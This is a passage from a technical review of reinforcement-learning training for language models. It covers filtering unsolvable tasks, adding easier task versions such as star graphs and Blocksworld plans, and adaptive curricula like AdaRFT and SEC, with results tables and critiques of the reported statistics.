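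*Magistral* also removes a problem if most of the model's attempts give the same answer and that answer differs from the stored one. This catches many errors in the stored answers, but it also removes correctly labeled problems where the model often makes the same mistake. If a model gives the same wrong answer in ten of 16 attempts and the right one in four, the check removes the problem, even though a 25% solve rate is excellent for training.

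Another possibility is to repair the task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P1-VL*, trained models on 8,033 physics problems, most of them with pictures. A 30-billion-parameter model attempted each problem 72 times, and they dropped those it solved more than 70% of the time. They gave the problems it never solved to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked that each question matched its picture and that no quantity was missing, and rewrote ambiguous wording. They excluded an unsolved problem only if this repair failed.

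A model that fails a problem 72 times in a row could still have a solve rate of up to about 4% on it, so some of these problems were probably sound but hard. Others may have failed because of the grading. The filter compared answers by fixed rules, while the grader in training also used a language model to recognize correct answers in an unexpected form. Rewriting the question doesn't help in either case, but keeping it in the set gives the model a chance to solve it during training.

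### The costs of filtering

Filtering takes a lot of computation. *Magistral* filtered 501,000 problems in two passes. At 16 attempts per problem, each pass took about 8 million attempts, so the two together used roughly 420 attempts for every problem kept. A filter makes N attempts at every task and saves G attempts, the size of a training group, each time training would have visited a removed task. If N and G are both eight and the filter removes 40% of the tasks, it saves as many attempts as it used after two and a half training passes over the data. Runs that repeat the same problems many times easily save more attempts than the filter used, while a single pass over a large set does not.

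Filtering with fewer attempts takes less compute but discards more tasks that the model could learn from. The table shows the chance that each filter discards a task that its reference model solves on 5% of attempts. A group of eight attempts at such a task would include both successes and failures about one time in three.

| Filter | Reference model | Attempts per task | What counts as solvable | Chance of ruling out a task with a 5% solve rate |
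|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The 12.7-billion-parameter model about to train | 5 | At least one success | 77% |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 8 | At least one success | 66% |
| *SwS* | Each model, after some reinforcement learning | 8 | At least two successes | 94% |
| *Magistral*, second pass | 24 billion parameters | 16 | At least one success | 44% |
| Cheng and colleagues, strong model | 30 billion parameters | 16 | At least one success | 44% |
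| Luo and colleagues | 30 billion parameters | 72 | At least one success, or a successful repair | Under 2.5% |

These losses may not matter much if other tasks teach the same skills, but they matter more when the hard tasks are the only ones of their kind, because a filter can then remove most of a subject. Cheng and colleagues' difficulty filter reduced science from 31,700 tasks to 3,600, or from 15% of the collection to 4%, while programming's share rose from 11% to 20%. Kazakov and Javat's rating cut-off shifted their set towards abstract algebra and topology and away from ordinary calculus. Resampling is a simple way to correct such imbalances. Lee and colleagues found that half of their mathematics problems were about combinatorics, so they resampled the data to give combinatorics, number theory, algebra and geometry equal shares.

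Cheng and colleagues also tested how filtering affects skills outside the training subject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either their full set of mathematics problems or the filtered set, which contains mostly harder problems. The table shows the best accuracy on each test during training.

| Test | Full set | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.8% | 78.6% |
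| AMC (competition mathematics) | 52.1% | 58.4% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programs) | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| HiTab (questions about tables) | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| MultiHiertt (questions about several tables) | 32.0% | 35.5% |

Filtering raised all three mathematics scores and lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, by nine points. The changes of about three points on the table tests could be chance, since the model answered no more than 200 questions on each. The fall on HumanEval is less likely to be chance, because accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps of training on the filtered set. The filter had mainly removed easy problems, so a developer training a small model for general use has a good reason to keep some tasks that the model already solves most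 of the time.

The labels also become outdated as the model trains. A filter applied at the start would have removed the problems that the model in Zhu and Han's experiment began to solve during training. It would also have removed the factual questions that Yang and colleagues' models never answered correctly before training but still learned from. While training *Magistral*'s larger model, the developers returned to problems they had filtered out earlier and removed those that the model had come to solve every time. Keeping the rejected tasks and retesting a sample of them every few hundred steps does the same with little compute.

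### Sets reduced for size

Some training sets are reduced without checking whether the model can solve the tasks. Kazakov and Javat cut Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, from 217,541 training examples to 10,000. They removed three kinds of puzzle that do not appear in the official test. They sampled from the other 35 so that each kind kept its share of the original data, and the proportions of easy, medium and hard puzzles matched those of the test. The difficulty labels came with the collection and did not depend on the model.

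With eight attempts per puzzle, one pass over the small set takes 80,000 attempts, compared with 1.7 million for the full collection. This kind of cut reduces the total number of attempts but leaves the share of wasted ones about the same. During training on the 10,000 puzzles, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy was between 3.3% and 12.7%, depending on the method used to update its parameters. At an average solve rate of 3.3%, at most 24% of groups of eight attempts can contain both right and wrong answers, and the share is lower if the successes are concentrated on a few kinds of puzzle.

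Filtering for solvability would have raised that share, and cutting the collection first would have made the filter practical. Sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 puzzles is 160,000 attempts, compared with about 3.5 million for the whole collection. The filter would need to work within each kind of puzzle and keep a minimum number of each, because otherwise the kinds hardest for the model would disappear from the training set.

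## Adding easier versions of an unsolvable task

Filtering removes an unsolvable task from the training set. A developer who needs the model to learn the task can instead keep it and add easier versions, hoping that what the model learns from them carries over. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, compared this with several more elaborate methods on a task that their model never solved.

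### Finding a path through a star

The task uses a star-shaped graph, which is a set of numbered nodes joined by links, with several branches running out from one center node. The model gets the list of links and the numbers of the center node and the node at the end of one branch. It has to write out every node on the path from the center to that node. The grader gives 1 for exactly the right path and 0 for anything else.

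A "10-by-10" graph has ten branches, and each path has ten nodes including the center, so the list contains 90 links. The model can fail by choosing the wrong branch or by misreading a link along the right one. The task needs no outside knowledge, and working backwards from the destination solves it in nine lookups with no choices to make.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for up to 1,000 steps with five attempts per graph. Ordinary training, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of scores, worked on 3-by-3 graphs, where the model succeeded about 20% of the time at the start. It changed nothing on 10-by-10 graphs because the model never earned a reward.

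### Why the "dense" rewards were also zero

Three other methods were meant to help when successes are scarce. All three learned the 3-by-3 graphs but stayed at zero on the 10-by-10 graphs.

VinePPO gives each step of an attempt its own credit. The model writes three new endings from the point before a step and three from the point after it, and the step's advantage is the difference between the two success rates. If the model never reaches the right answer from any point, both rates are always zero, so this dense reward is zero at every step. Using more endings per point did not help, and neither did training for about five times as long.

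Progress rewards work in a similar way, except that another model, called the prover, writes the endings. The default prover is the untrained model, given four tries at each ending, and it never succeeded either. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the 10-by-10 graphs. With these provers, 50–60% of the steps received nonzero credit, but the trained model still solved nothing and often filled its responses with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect, but did not test, that the provers worked so differently from the model in training that steps that helped a prover did not help the model.

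Best-of-N training rewards the model when at least one of N attempts is right (here N was 8), which should encourage varied attempts. It failed even on 5-by-5 graphs, which the model can learn with ordinary training. With the usual weak penalty for departing from the original model, the responses broke down into repeated characters. A stronger penalty kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

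Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the breakdown to very large penalties for failures when the model almost always fails. Their formula does not quite support this. It gives a failure the weight N(1 − f^(N−1))/(1 − f^N), where f is the failure probability, and for N = 8 this is between 7 and 8 whatever the value of f. A more likely cause is that there were almost no successes to balance the penalties, which is also how *R3L* explains such breakdowns.

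### Which easier graphs helped

They then went back to ordinary training and changed only the data, mixing the 10-by-10 graphs with an equal number of smaller ones.

| Graphs added | Links in the list | Links on the correct path | Result on 10-by-10 graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 | 20 | 4 | About 85% solved |
| 2-by-5 (two branches) | 8 | 4 | Not learned |
| 5-by-2 (paths of two nodes) | 5 | 1 | Not learned |
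| All three | 5 to 20 | 1 to 4 | Learned |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average reward rose to about 0.5 and stopped, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. A developer watching only the average reward might mistake this for normal progress.

The model can learn very little from the 5-by-2 graphs, because the center is linked directly to the destination and the correct answer is just the two numbers named in the question. With the 2-by-5 graphs, the model learned to look at two branches and then answer, which is enough when there are only two.

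The habit of checking two branches can't be the whole explanation. A model that checks two branches out of ten and follows them correctly would find the destination about 20% of the time, which is often enough for ordinary training to work well. The model probably also failed to follow long branches through a list of 90 links, having practiced on lists of eight. The 5-by-5 graphs have both more branches and a longer list than the 2-by-5 graphs, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

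When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four graph sizes equally, the model learned all of them and the reward reached 1.0. They recommend this to developers because it avoids guessing which easier version will work. The advice is sensible, but the mixture included the 5-by-5 graphs, which were enough by themselves, so the result shows that the unhelpful easy tasks did no serious harm here. Prakash and Buvanesh did not try mixing 2-by-5 and 5-by-2 graphs without the 5-by-5 ones.

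### What carries over from the easy task

They attribute this to skills the model learns on the easier graphs, such as following a branch to its end, returning to the center and trying the next branch. The model then only needs to combine a few familiar moves, rather than produce a long series of correct tokens by luck, so a correct attempt at the hard task becomes likely enough to appear in a group of attempts.

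The strongest evidence for this comes from one of the stronger provers, which Prakash and Buvanesh had trained only on 5-by-5 graphs. It solved about 65% of the 10-by-10 graphs. Including 10-by-10 graphs in training raised this to about 85%, so most of the improvement came from the easier 5-by-5 graphs.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of transfer in word problems that combine several quantities into one result. The study trained Llama 3.2 1B with GRPO on problems with 2 to 10 quantities. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems with 13 quantities or with 16 or more. Afterwards, it solved 85% of those with 13 and 53% of those with 16 or more. The harder problems require the same operation as the easy ones, repeated more times, much as a 10-by-10 graph requires more of the same steps as a 5-by-5 graph.

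The star-graph experiment used one synthetic task and one small model. The remedy also requires a version of the task that the model can already solve sometimes. A task generator can usually produce one, but for a software repair or a research problem, someone has to work out what an easier version would be. Prakash and Buvanesh also found that supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions helped on the graphs, but they left it out of the comparison.

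### Blocks, and a ladder with a missing rung

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tests adding easier versions of several tasks, using two model families. The method is called E2H Reasoner, for "easy to hard". In one task, Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. A one-step plan means choosing the right move out of four.

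They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,600 steps and varied only the plan lengths in the training set, which were mixed in equal shares. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Plan lengths in training | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps (never in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
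| 4 and 6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0.0 | 55.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 21.1 | 2.6 |

Adding four-step plans did not help the model learn the six-step ones, because it could not solve the four-step plans either. It learned the six-step plans only when the training set extended down to one-step plans. This agrees with the star-graph result and shows that the added tasks must be easy enough for the model being trained to solve.

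The model learned two-step plans without training on one-step plans, even though it initially scored 0.0% on the two-step ones. Parashar and colleagues test each problem with a single answer made of the most probable tokens, but training uses random samples, some of which must have succeeded. A zero on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can learn a task.

They also tried changing the shares during training. Their best method places the four levels at positions 0 to 3 and moves a point x from 0 to 3 over a run of length T. At time t, x = 3(t/T)^β, where β controls how fast the point moves early on. The method samples level k in proportion to exp(−(x − k)²/(2σ²)), so levels near the point come up most often. With β = 0.25 and σ = 0.75, one-step plans make up about 69% of the samples at the start and about 4% after a tenth of the run.

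This setting brought the model to 32.9% on six-step plans. The equal mix scored 21.1% in one of Parashar and colleagues' comparisons and 26.3% in another, so a difference of about five points may be noise, and the gain over the mix is probably real but modest. Every other schedule they tried on Blocksworld did worse than the equal mix. Two slower settings of the same formula scored 10.5% and 2.0%, training on one level after another scored 5.8%, and a cosine schedule scored 0.0%. They think too much time on easy plans teaches the model shortcuts that fail on longer ones. A different setting was best for Countdown, and their main results report the best of three settings for each task. A developer who can do only one run would be safer with the equal mix.

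### Hard tasks that did not need easier ones

Adding easier versions can also hurt a model that can learn from the hard task, because attempts at the easy ones take up part of the training run. Parashar and colleagues repeated the Blocksworld experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved 1.0% of six-step plans before training. After training on six-step plans alone, it solved 72.4% of them and 48.3% of eight-step plans. After training on all four levels in equal shares, it solved 38.3% and 14.6%, and the best schedule gave 53.3% and 23.2%.

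The starting score did not predict whether a model could learn from the hard task alone. Llama 3.2 3B also began at 1.0% on six-step plans, but training on them alone left it at zero on every level, while training on the equal mix raised it to 38.9%. A short trial run on the hard task would have revealed the difference between the two models.

A larger model also learned a harder star graph task without easier graphs in its training set. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) used graphs with 25 branches of length 20. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 50 test graphs in 16 attempts each. In ordinary training with 256 attempts per step, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps and then rose.

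The 800 failed attempts before training only showed that the average solve rate was below about 0.4%. The 250 training steps contained about 64,000 attempts, and a solve rate of just 0.01% would have produced about six successes among them. The model was therefore probably in the "rarely solved" category from the start. When Tiwari and colleagues also let GPT-5.2 rewrite the instructions during training, the reward began to rise at around step 50. For a developer with one small model and a limited budget, 200 steps with almost no reward are a good reason to add easier graphs anyway.

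### Mixtures that failed

Mixing every available difficulty has failed in at least one experiment. Motwani and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long chains of school mathematics problems by training it in stages. When they instead trained the same model on an equal mixture of chains of one to five problems, using the same amount of computation, accuracy on the long chains did not improve. Training only on chains of five did not help either.

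The untrained model already solved some chains of every length in the mixture, so a lack of successes does not explain this. Motwani and colleagues point to a model's attempts becoming less varied during reinforcement learning, after which it stops improving. They think each new chain length in the staged version restarts exploration.

Mordig and colleagues found the opposite on their word problems, where a random mixture did as well as training from easy to hard (53% against 52% for Llama 3.2 1B on the longest problems). They saw no consistent benefit from ordering in any of their models. Both groups used synthetic arithmetic, GRPO-style training and models of similar size, so it is hard to predict which result a new task will follow. The equal mixture is easy to try and often works, and staged training is the obvious next step when it fails.

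### A wildfire map in six difficulties

The same pattern appears outside language models. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, trained simple agents to drive a fire engine across an 8-by-8 grid without touching burning tiles. A search program changed tiles on the hardest map to make five easier ones, with difficulty spaced as evenly as possible. The agents used Q-learning, an older method that estimates the future reward for each move from each position.

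An agent trained only on the hardest map for 300,000 steps never reached the goal in testing. Its average reward was 0, which suggests that it had learned to avoid the fire and stay put. An agent that started on the second-hardest map and moved to the hardest also scored 0%, although it trained for only 100,000 steps in total. Agents that started on any of the four easier maps and worked upwards reached the goal 100% of the time. The shortest of these sequences took 150,000 steps, half as many as training on the hardest map alone.

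Liu and David also trained agents on 30 random sequences of six maps. These agents succeeded 10% of the time on average with 10,000 steps per map and 63% with 100,000. Sorting the random maps by difficulty made almost no difference. Agents trained on the generated sequence succeeded every time at every budget, so including suitable intermediate maps mattered more than ordering maps by difficulty.

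These agents are only loosely comparable to a language model. They get small rewards and penalties along the way, so they do not face the all-zero updates of GRPO. They also carry estimates about particular grid positions from one map to the next, which is closer to remembering a route than to learning a skill.

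## Changing the task mix as the model improves

A large collection of tasks usually contains some that suit a small model at the start of training and others that suit it later. Controllers for task generators change the tasks themselves, but a developer with a fixed pool can still build a curriculum by changing how often the model trains on each task.

### Origins

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who introduced curriculum learning in 2009. They claimed that ordering examples from easy to hard makes a network easier to train and improves its results on new examples. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea because easy tasks give some reward when hard ones give none.

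In teacher-student curriculum learning, which Tambet Matiisen and colleagues proposed in 2017, a second program acts as the teacher and picks the tasks on which the student's scores are changing fastest. Later methods such as PAIRED and ACCEL design new environments for the agent, favoring those with high *regret*, meaning that the agent falls well short of the best achievable score. Frontier Learning's regret score is a simple version of this measure.

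### Signals for choosing tasks

Many curricula for language models favor tasks with a middling solve rate. A pass/fail reward with solve rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. Chen, Lu and colleagues derive a related quantity for GRPO. In a large group, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)). Ignoring the sign, the average advantage is

p√((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p)√(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

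The formula estimates how much the model can learn from a task, because larger advantages give larger updates. It assumes that the group's average reward equals p, but in a group of eight attempts at a hard task the average is usually zero, so the true value is lower.

| Solve rate | Variance, p(1 − p) | Average advantage, large group | Average advantage, group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
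| 10% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.005 |

Another signal is *learning progress*, the change in a task's solve rate over recent training:

LP = p(now) − p(earlier)

Some methods ignore the sign of the change in solve rate, so a task the model is forgetting also gets more practice. The difference between two solve-rate estimates is noisy. If a developer measures an unchanging solve rate of 50% twice, with 32 attempts each time, the two results typically differ by about 12 points. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, point out a more serious limit for zero-reward tasks. Past progress is zero both for a task that is about to become solvable and for one that is impossible, so it can't distinguish them.

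They also show that the task with the highest learning progress is the best choice only if all tasks matter equally, practice on one task does not affect the others, and that practice does not change how well the model learns later. Curricula are useful mainly because the last two conditions are false. Their own method uses a language model to predict, before training starts, which tasks are likely to help with which others. On 256 goals in the game Craftax, it made substantial progress towards some target goals where learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. The learners were game-playing agents, so this is weak evidence of how well the method would work for mathematics or code.

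A third approach keeps a single target difficulty and moves it up or down according to recent reward.

### AdaRFT

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, use a moving target in a method called AdaRFT:

1. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model attempts each of 10,000 problems 128 times. A problem's difficulty is the percentage of attempts that failed.
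2. The target difficulty T starts at 0.
3. At each step, the model in training attempts the 1,024 problems whose difficulty is closest to T, and the procedure updates it.
4. The procedure calculates the average reward R and moves the target: T ← T + 50 × tanh(2(R − 0.5)). T stays within the range of difficulties in the pool.

The tanh function is roughly a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, which limits how far the target can move in one step. An average reward of 0.6 raises the target by about 10 points, and 0.8 raises it by about 27. A batch with no successes lowers it by 38, so when problems are too hard, the curriculum moves to easier ones within a step or two.

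The scores only have to put the problems in roughly the right order, because the target adjusts to the model. When Shi and colleagues trained a general 7-billion-parameter model on problems that the scoring model had solved at least 85% of the time, the trained model's early reward was only 0.4 to 0.6. A fixed filter based on the scoring model would have rejected many of these problems as too easy.

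The experiments compared AdaRFT with ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), with PPO on only the problems solved more than 10% but less than 90% of the time, and with a schedule that raised difficulty at a constant rate. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests after 100 steps.

| Model and pool | Random sampling | Filtered pool | Constant rate | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
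| 1.5 billion, mostly hard | 37.4% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| 1.5 billion, balanced | 37.2% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| 1.5 billion, mostly easy | 38.5% | 38.2% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| 7 billion, mostly hard | 44.2% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 46.8% |
| 7 billion, balanced | 44.7% | 44.6% | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| 7 billion, mostly easy | 45.1% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 45.9% |

Each figure comes from one run, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but AdaRFT came first in all six rows. The gain in speed was larger. On the mostly hard pool, the smaller model needed 43 more steps with random sampling to match the result it had reached with AdaRFT by step 60.

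That comparison leaves out the attempts used to score the problems. The scoring model made 1.28 million attempts, while 100 training steps at one attempt per problem take only about 102,000. A developer who trains one model once would therefore use far more attempts on scoring than the curriculum saves, though later runs can reuse the scores. Shi and colleagues also tried difficulty ratings from GPT-4o, which need no attempts. These still beat random sampling, but by less.

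On the smaller model, a target reward of 0.5 gave higher accuracy than 0.2, which keeps the model on hard problems, or 0.8, which keeps it on easy ones.

### Self-Evolving Curriculum

Chen, Lu and colleagues treat the choice of tasks as a *multi-armed bandit*, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Here the machines are categories of task, such as difficulty levels, and the payoffs change as the model learns. The method, SEC, keeps an estimate Q for each category, starting at 0. After each step it updates the categories it used:

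Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

Here r is the average absolute advantage in that category, and α sets how quickly old results fade. SEC samples each category with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), so a lower τ concentrates sampling on the categories with the highest Q. If τ is 0.5, SEC samples a category with Q = 0.8 about five times as often as one with Q = 0. The model therefore still tries the unsolved category occasionally, and SEC can detect when the model starts to succeed on it. *DUMP* (2025) uses the same payoff with a different sampling rule, and *Ladders of Thought* (2026) uses the gain in accuracy as the payoff.

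The experiments used GRPO on three kinds of puzzle and on mathematics. For the puzzles, the models trained on the three easiest levels and were tested on a harder one. The table compares random sampling, a fixed order from easy to hard, and SEC.

| Test | 3 billion: random | 3 billion: easy to hard | 3 billion: SEC | 7 billion: random | 7 billion: easy to hard | 7 billion: SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
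| Countdown, harder level | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra logic puzzles, harder level | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D patterns, harder level | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

SEC helped the smaller model more. The smaller model scored about six points higher with SEC than with random sampling on each of the harder puzzle levels, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on two of them. The AIME gains look large in relative terms, but the test had only 30 problems with eight answers each, and the smaller model went from 18 correct answers out of 240 to 24. On the levels the models had trained on, SEC and random sampling were usually within two or three points of each other.

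SEC's payoff has a flaw when the grader gives partial credit. On the puzzles, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so a group with four well-formatted wrong answers and four badly formatted ones has the same average absolute advantage as a group with four correct answers and four wrong ones. SEC could therefore favor a category in which the model is only learning the format.

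### How solve rates drift

Both methods assume that the right tasks change during training. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) measured this change. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for one pass over GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. At 14 points in the run, including the start and end, the model attempted the same 1,495 problems 32 times each.

The average solve rate rose from 65.5% to 79.8%. For individual problems, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates averaged 28 points, but much of this is probably noise. A problem with a constant solve rate of 50%, measured 14 times with 32 attempts each, would show a gap of about 30 points by chance alone. Many of the reversals in direction are probably noise too. With a threshold of 12.5 points for counting a change, 53% of the problems changed direction at least once, compared with only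 5% at a threshold of 25 points.

Turnover among problems of medium difficulty is better evidence of drift. At the start, 270 problems had solve rates between 37.5% and 62.5%. Only 56 of them were in that range at the end, along with 104 others that had started outside it. Noise also moves problems into and out of the range, and only 59% of the original group remained after 100 steps, but training probably accounts for most of the later fall to 21%.

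The ranking of the problems changed much less. The rank correlation between the first and last measurements was 0.81, so the hardest problems at the start were mostly still the hardest at the end. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports a similar pattern on MATH, where the accuracy gap between difficulty levels widened and then held steady.

A list sorted once, before training, can keep a useful order even after its solve rates are out of date. Li and colleagues trained a model on such a list, from easy to hard. At step 5,500, the model solved the next 500 problems 56% of the time, up from 40% before training. At step 6,500, its solve rate on the next 500 had risen only from 13.6% to 15.4%, although it had by then trained on about 6,500 easier problems.

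### Moving beyond medium difficulty

Li and colleagues then tested whether a model should stay with medium problems or move on to harder ones. They defined five overlapping bands by the number of successes in a group of eight attempts: 5–7, 4–6, 3–5, 2–4 and 1–3. Only groups in the active band contributed to the update. One version stayed in the 3–5 band. The staged version began with the easiest band and moved to the next when accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving, each time restarting from the best saved copy of the model.

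| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.6% | 64.1% | 64.6% | 64.4% |
| List sorted once, easy to hard | 65.4% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.2% |
| Medium band (3–5) throughout | 64.6% | 64.2% | 64.7% | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to the 2–4 band | 65.6% | 65.4% | 66.8% | 65.9% |
| Staged, then 100 updates in the 1–3 band | 63.5% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 64.1% |

The staged version beat the medium band in all three runs, by 13, 15 and 28 problems out of the 1,319 in the test. The average lead is 1.4 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs is 0.8 for the staged version and 0.2 for the medium band. With only three runs, a 95% interval for the lead is about −0.1 to 2.9 points. The true lead may be somewhat larger, because Li and colleagues reported the other methods' best scores on the test itself but chose the staged checkpoint on separate problems.

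Re-estimating difficulty throughout training beats sorting the tasks once by only 0.7 points, and the lead nearly vanishes in two of the runs. The experiment gives little reason to keep re-estimating.

Training only on medium problems throughout was no better than ordinary GRPO. A likely reason is that the medium band excludes groups with one, two, six or seven successes, all of which GRPO can learn from.

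Test accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points in every run after the move to the hardest band. Longer training, rather than the harder problems, may explain some of this drop. In two of the three runs, 100 more updates in the 2–4 band, starting from the same saved copy of the model, also lowered accuracy on the separate problems, from 64% to 55% in one and from 68% to 56% in the other. Li and colleagues don't report test accuracy after these extra updates, so the two bands can't be compared directly on the test.

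*CVPO* (2026) uses a similar rule, giving more weight to harder questions once the model's progress stalls.

### Curricula that collapsed and curricula that prevented collapse

Two student projects at Stanford tested curricula on Countdown with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning. Both used a method related to GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the spread of the rewards.

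One student project aimed for a 50% solve rate. It fitted a simple formula that predicts difficulty from features of the puzzle, such as the size of the numbers, and refitted it as results came in. The model solved 64.5% of 200 test puzzles, compared with 59.0% for random sampling and 63.4% for a fixed schedule. The gain over random sampling is 11 puzzles, which could be due to chance. For some runs, the figures in the report's text differ from those in its table. The fixed schedule had collapsed in earlier trials, when difficulty rose faster than the model learned, and it worked only after the student raised the difficulty more slowly.

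The other project trained on puzzles with three numbers before puzzles with four. The reward fell to zero by about step 60, and the final model solved none of 50 test puzzles in 16 attempts each. With identical settings but puzzles ordered by the starting model's scores, the final model solved 16 of the 50. With a different schedule and a lower learning rate, it solved 39 (78%). The model trained with random sampling solved 38, though the project elsewhere reports about 80% for it. Random sampling did better on single attempts, 59% of which succeeded, compared with 33% for the curriculum.

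The experiment doesn't really test whether difficulty should be measured on the model itself, though the result seems to support doing so. The student attempted only about 20,000 of the 490,000 puzzles, twice each, and the unscored puzzles came after these in the order. Each stage drew from at least a third of the set, so at least seven in eight of the available puzzles had no score. The "model-scored" order was therefore close to random, and the collapse may show only that a strict order is risky. The curriculum runs also used groups of two attempts, while random sampling used groups of eight, and a group of two contains both a success and a failure at most half the time.

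A curriculum can also make training steadier. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown four times with each method. Ordinary GRPO reached 43–47% accuracy in two runs and collapsed to 7.7% in the other two. All four runs with a fixed easy-to-hard schedule reached at least 19.2%, and all four with a schedule that adapted to the model's results reached at least 25.1%. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because if curricula made no difference, both collapses would still occur in the ordinary GRPO runs about one time in eleven. SEC also kept training steadier when the 3-billion-parameter model trained on three kinds of puzzle together. Its accuracy on harder Countdown puzzles collapsed partway through with random sampling but stayed steady with SEC.

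### When practice at one difficulty helps another

An easy-to-hard order works only if practice at one level also helps at others. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, give a way to measure this. Let g_i be the gradient for difficulty level i, the list of numbers that says how the model's error on that level responds to each parameter. A small training step on level j changes the error on level i by about −η(g_i · g_j), where η is the step size. The dot product g_i · g_j is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Training on level i itself would change its error by −η(g_i · g_i), so the ratio

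Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i)

shows how useful a step on level j is for level i. A ratio of 1 means that it helps as much as direct practice, 0 means no help, and a negative value means harm.

One study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task with supervised fine-tuning. Its mixed schedule follows the easy-to-hard order but replaces half of each stage with random examples. The study's proposed method adjusts the share of each kind of task during training according to the measured ratios.

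| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random | Adjusted by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| Synthetic school mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Python functions | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

On Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept reducing the error on the easier ones, so the model lost little when it moved on to harder puzzles. The ratios were much lower for mathematics and code, which suggests that the model needed to keep practicing the easier problems. This explanation is plausible, but the mathematics and code tests had only 200 problems each, and scores under their fixed schedules differ by five to eight problems. Only Sudoku, with 1,000 test puzzles, shows a clear difference between easy-to-hard and random order.

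Ding and Ye mainly measured whether hard tasks help with easy ones. A developer with zero-reward tasks needs to know the opposite, and their argument extends to that case if the solve rate takes the place of the error. The gradient of a task's solve rate is p × s, where s is the average direction of its successful attempts. A small step in direction g on other tasks therefore changes the solve rate by about

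Δp ≈ η × p × (s · g)

The change is proportional to p, so practice on other tasks multiplies a small solve rate instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If a task is solved 0.001% of the time, its solve rate must double ten times to reach 1%. Practice helps only if s · g is positive, meaning that successful attempts at the hard task use steps that the easier task rewards. This fits the star-graph experiment, in which practice on some smaller graphs helped and practice on others did nothing.

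### Speed and final accuracy

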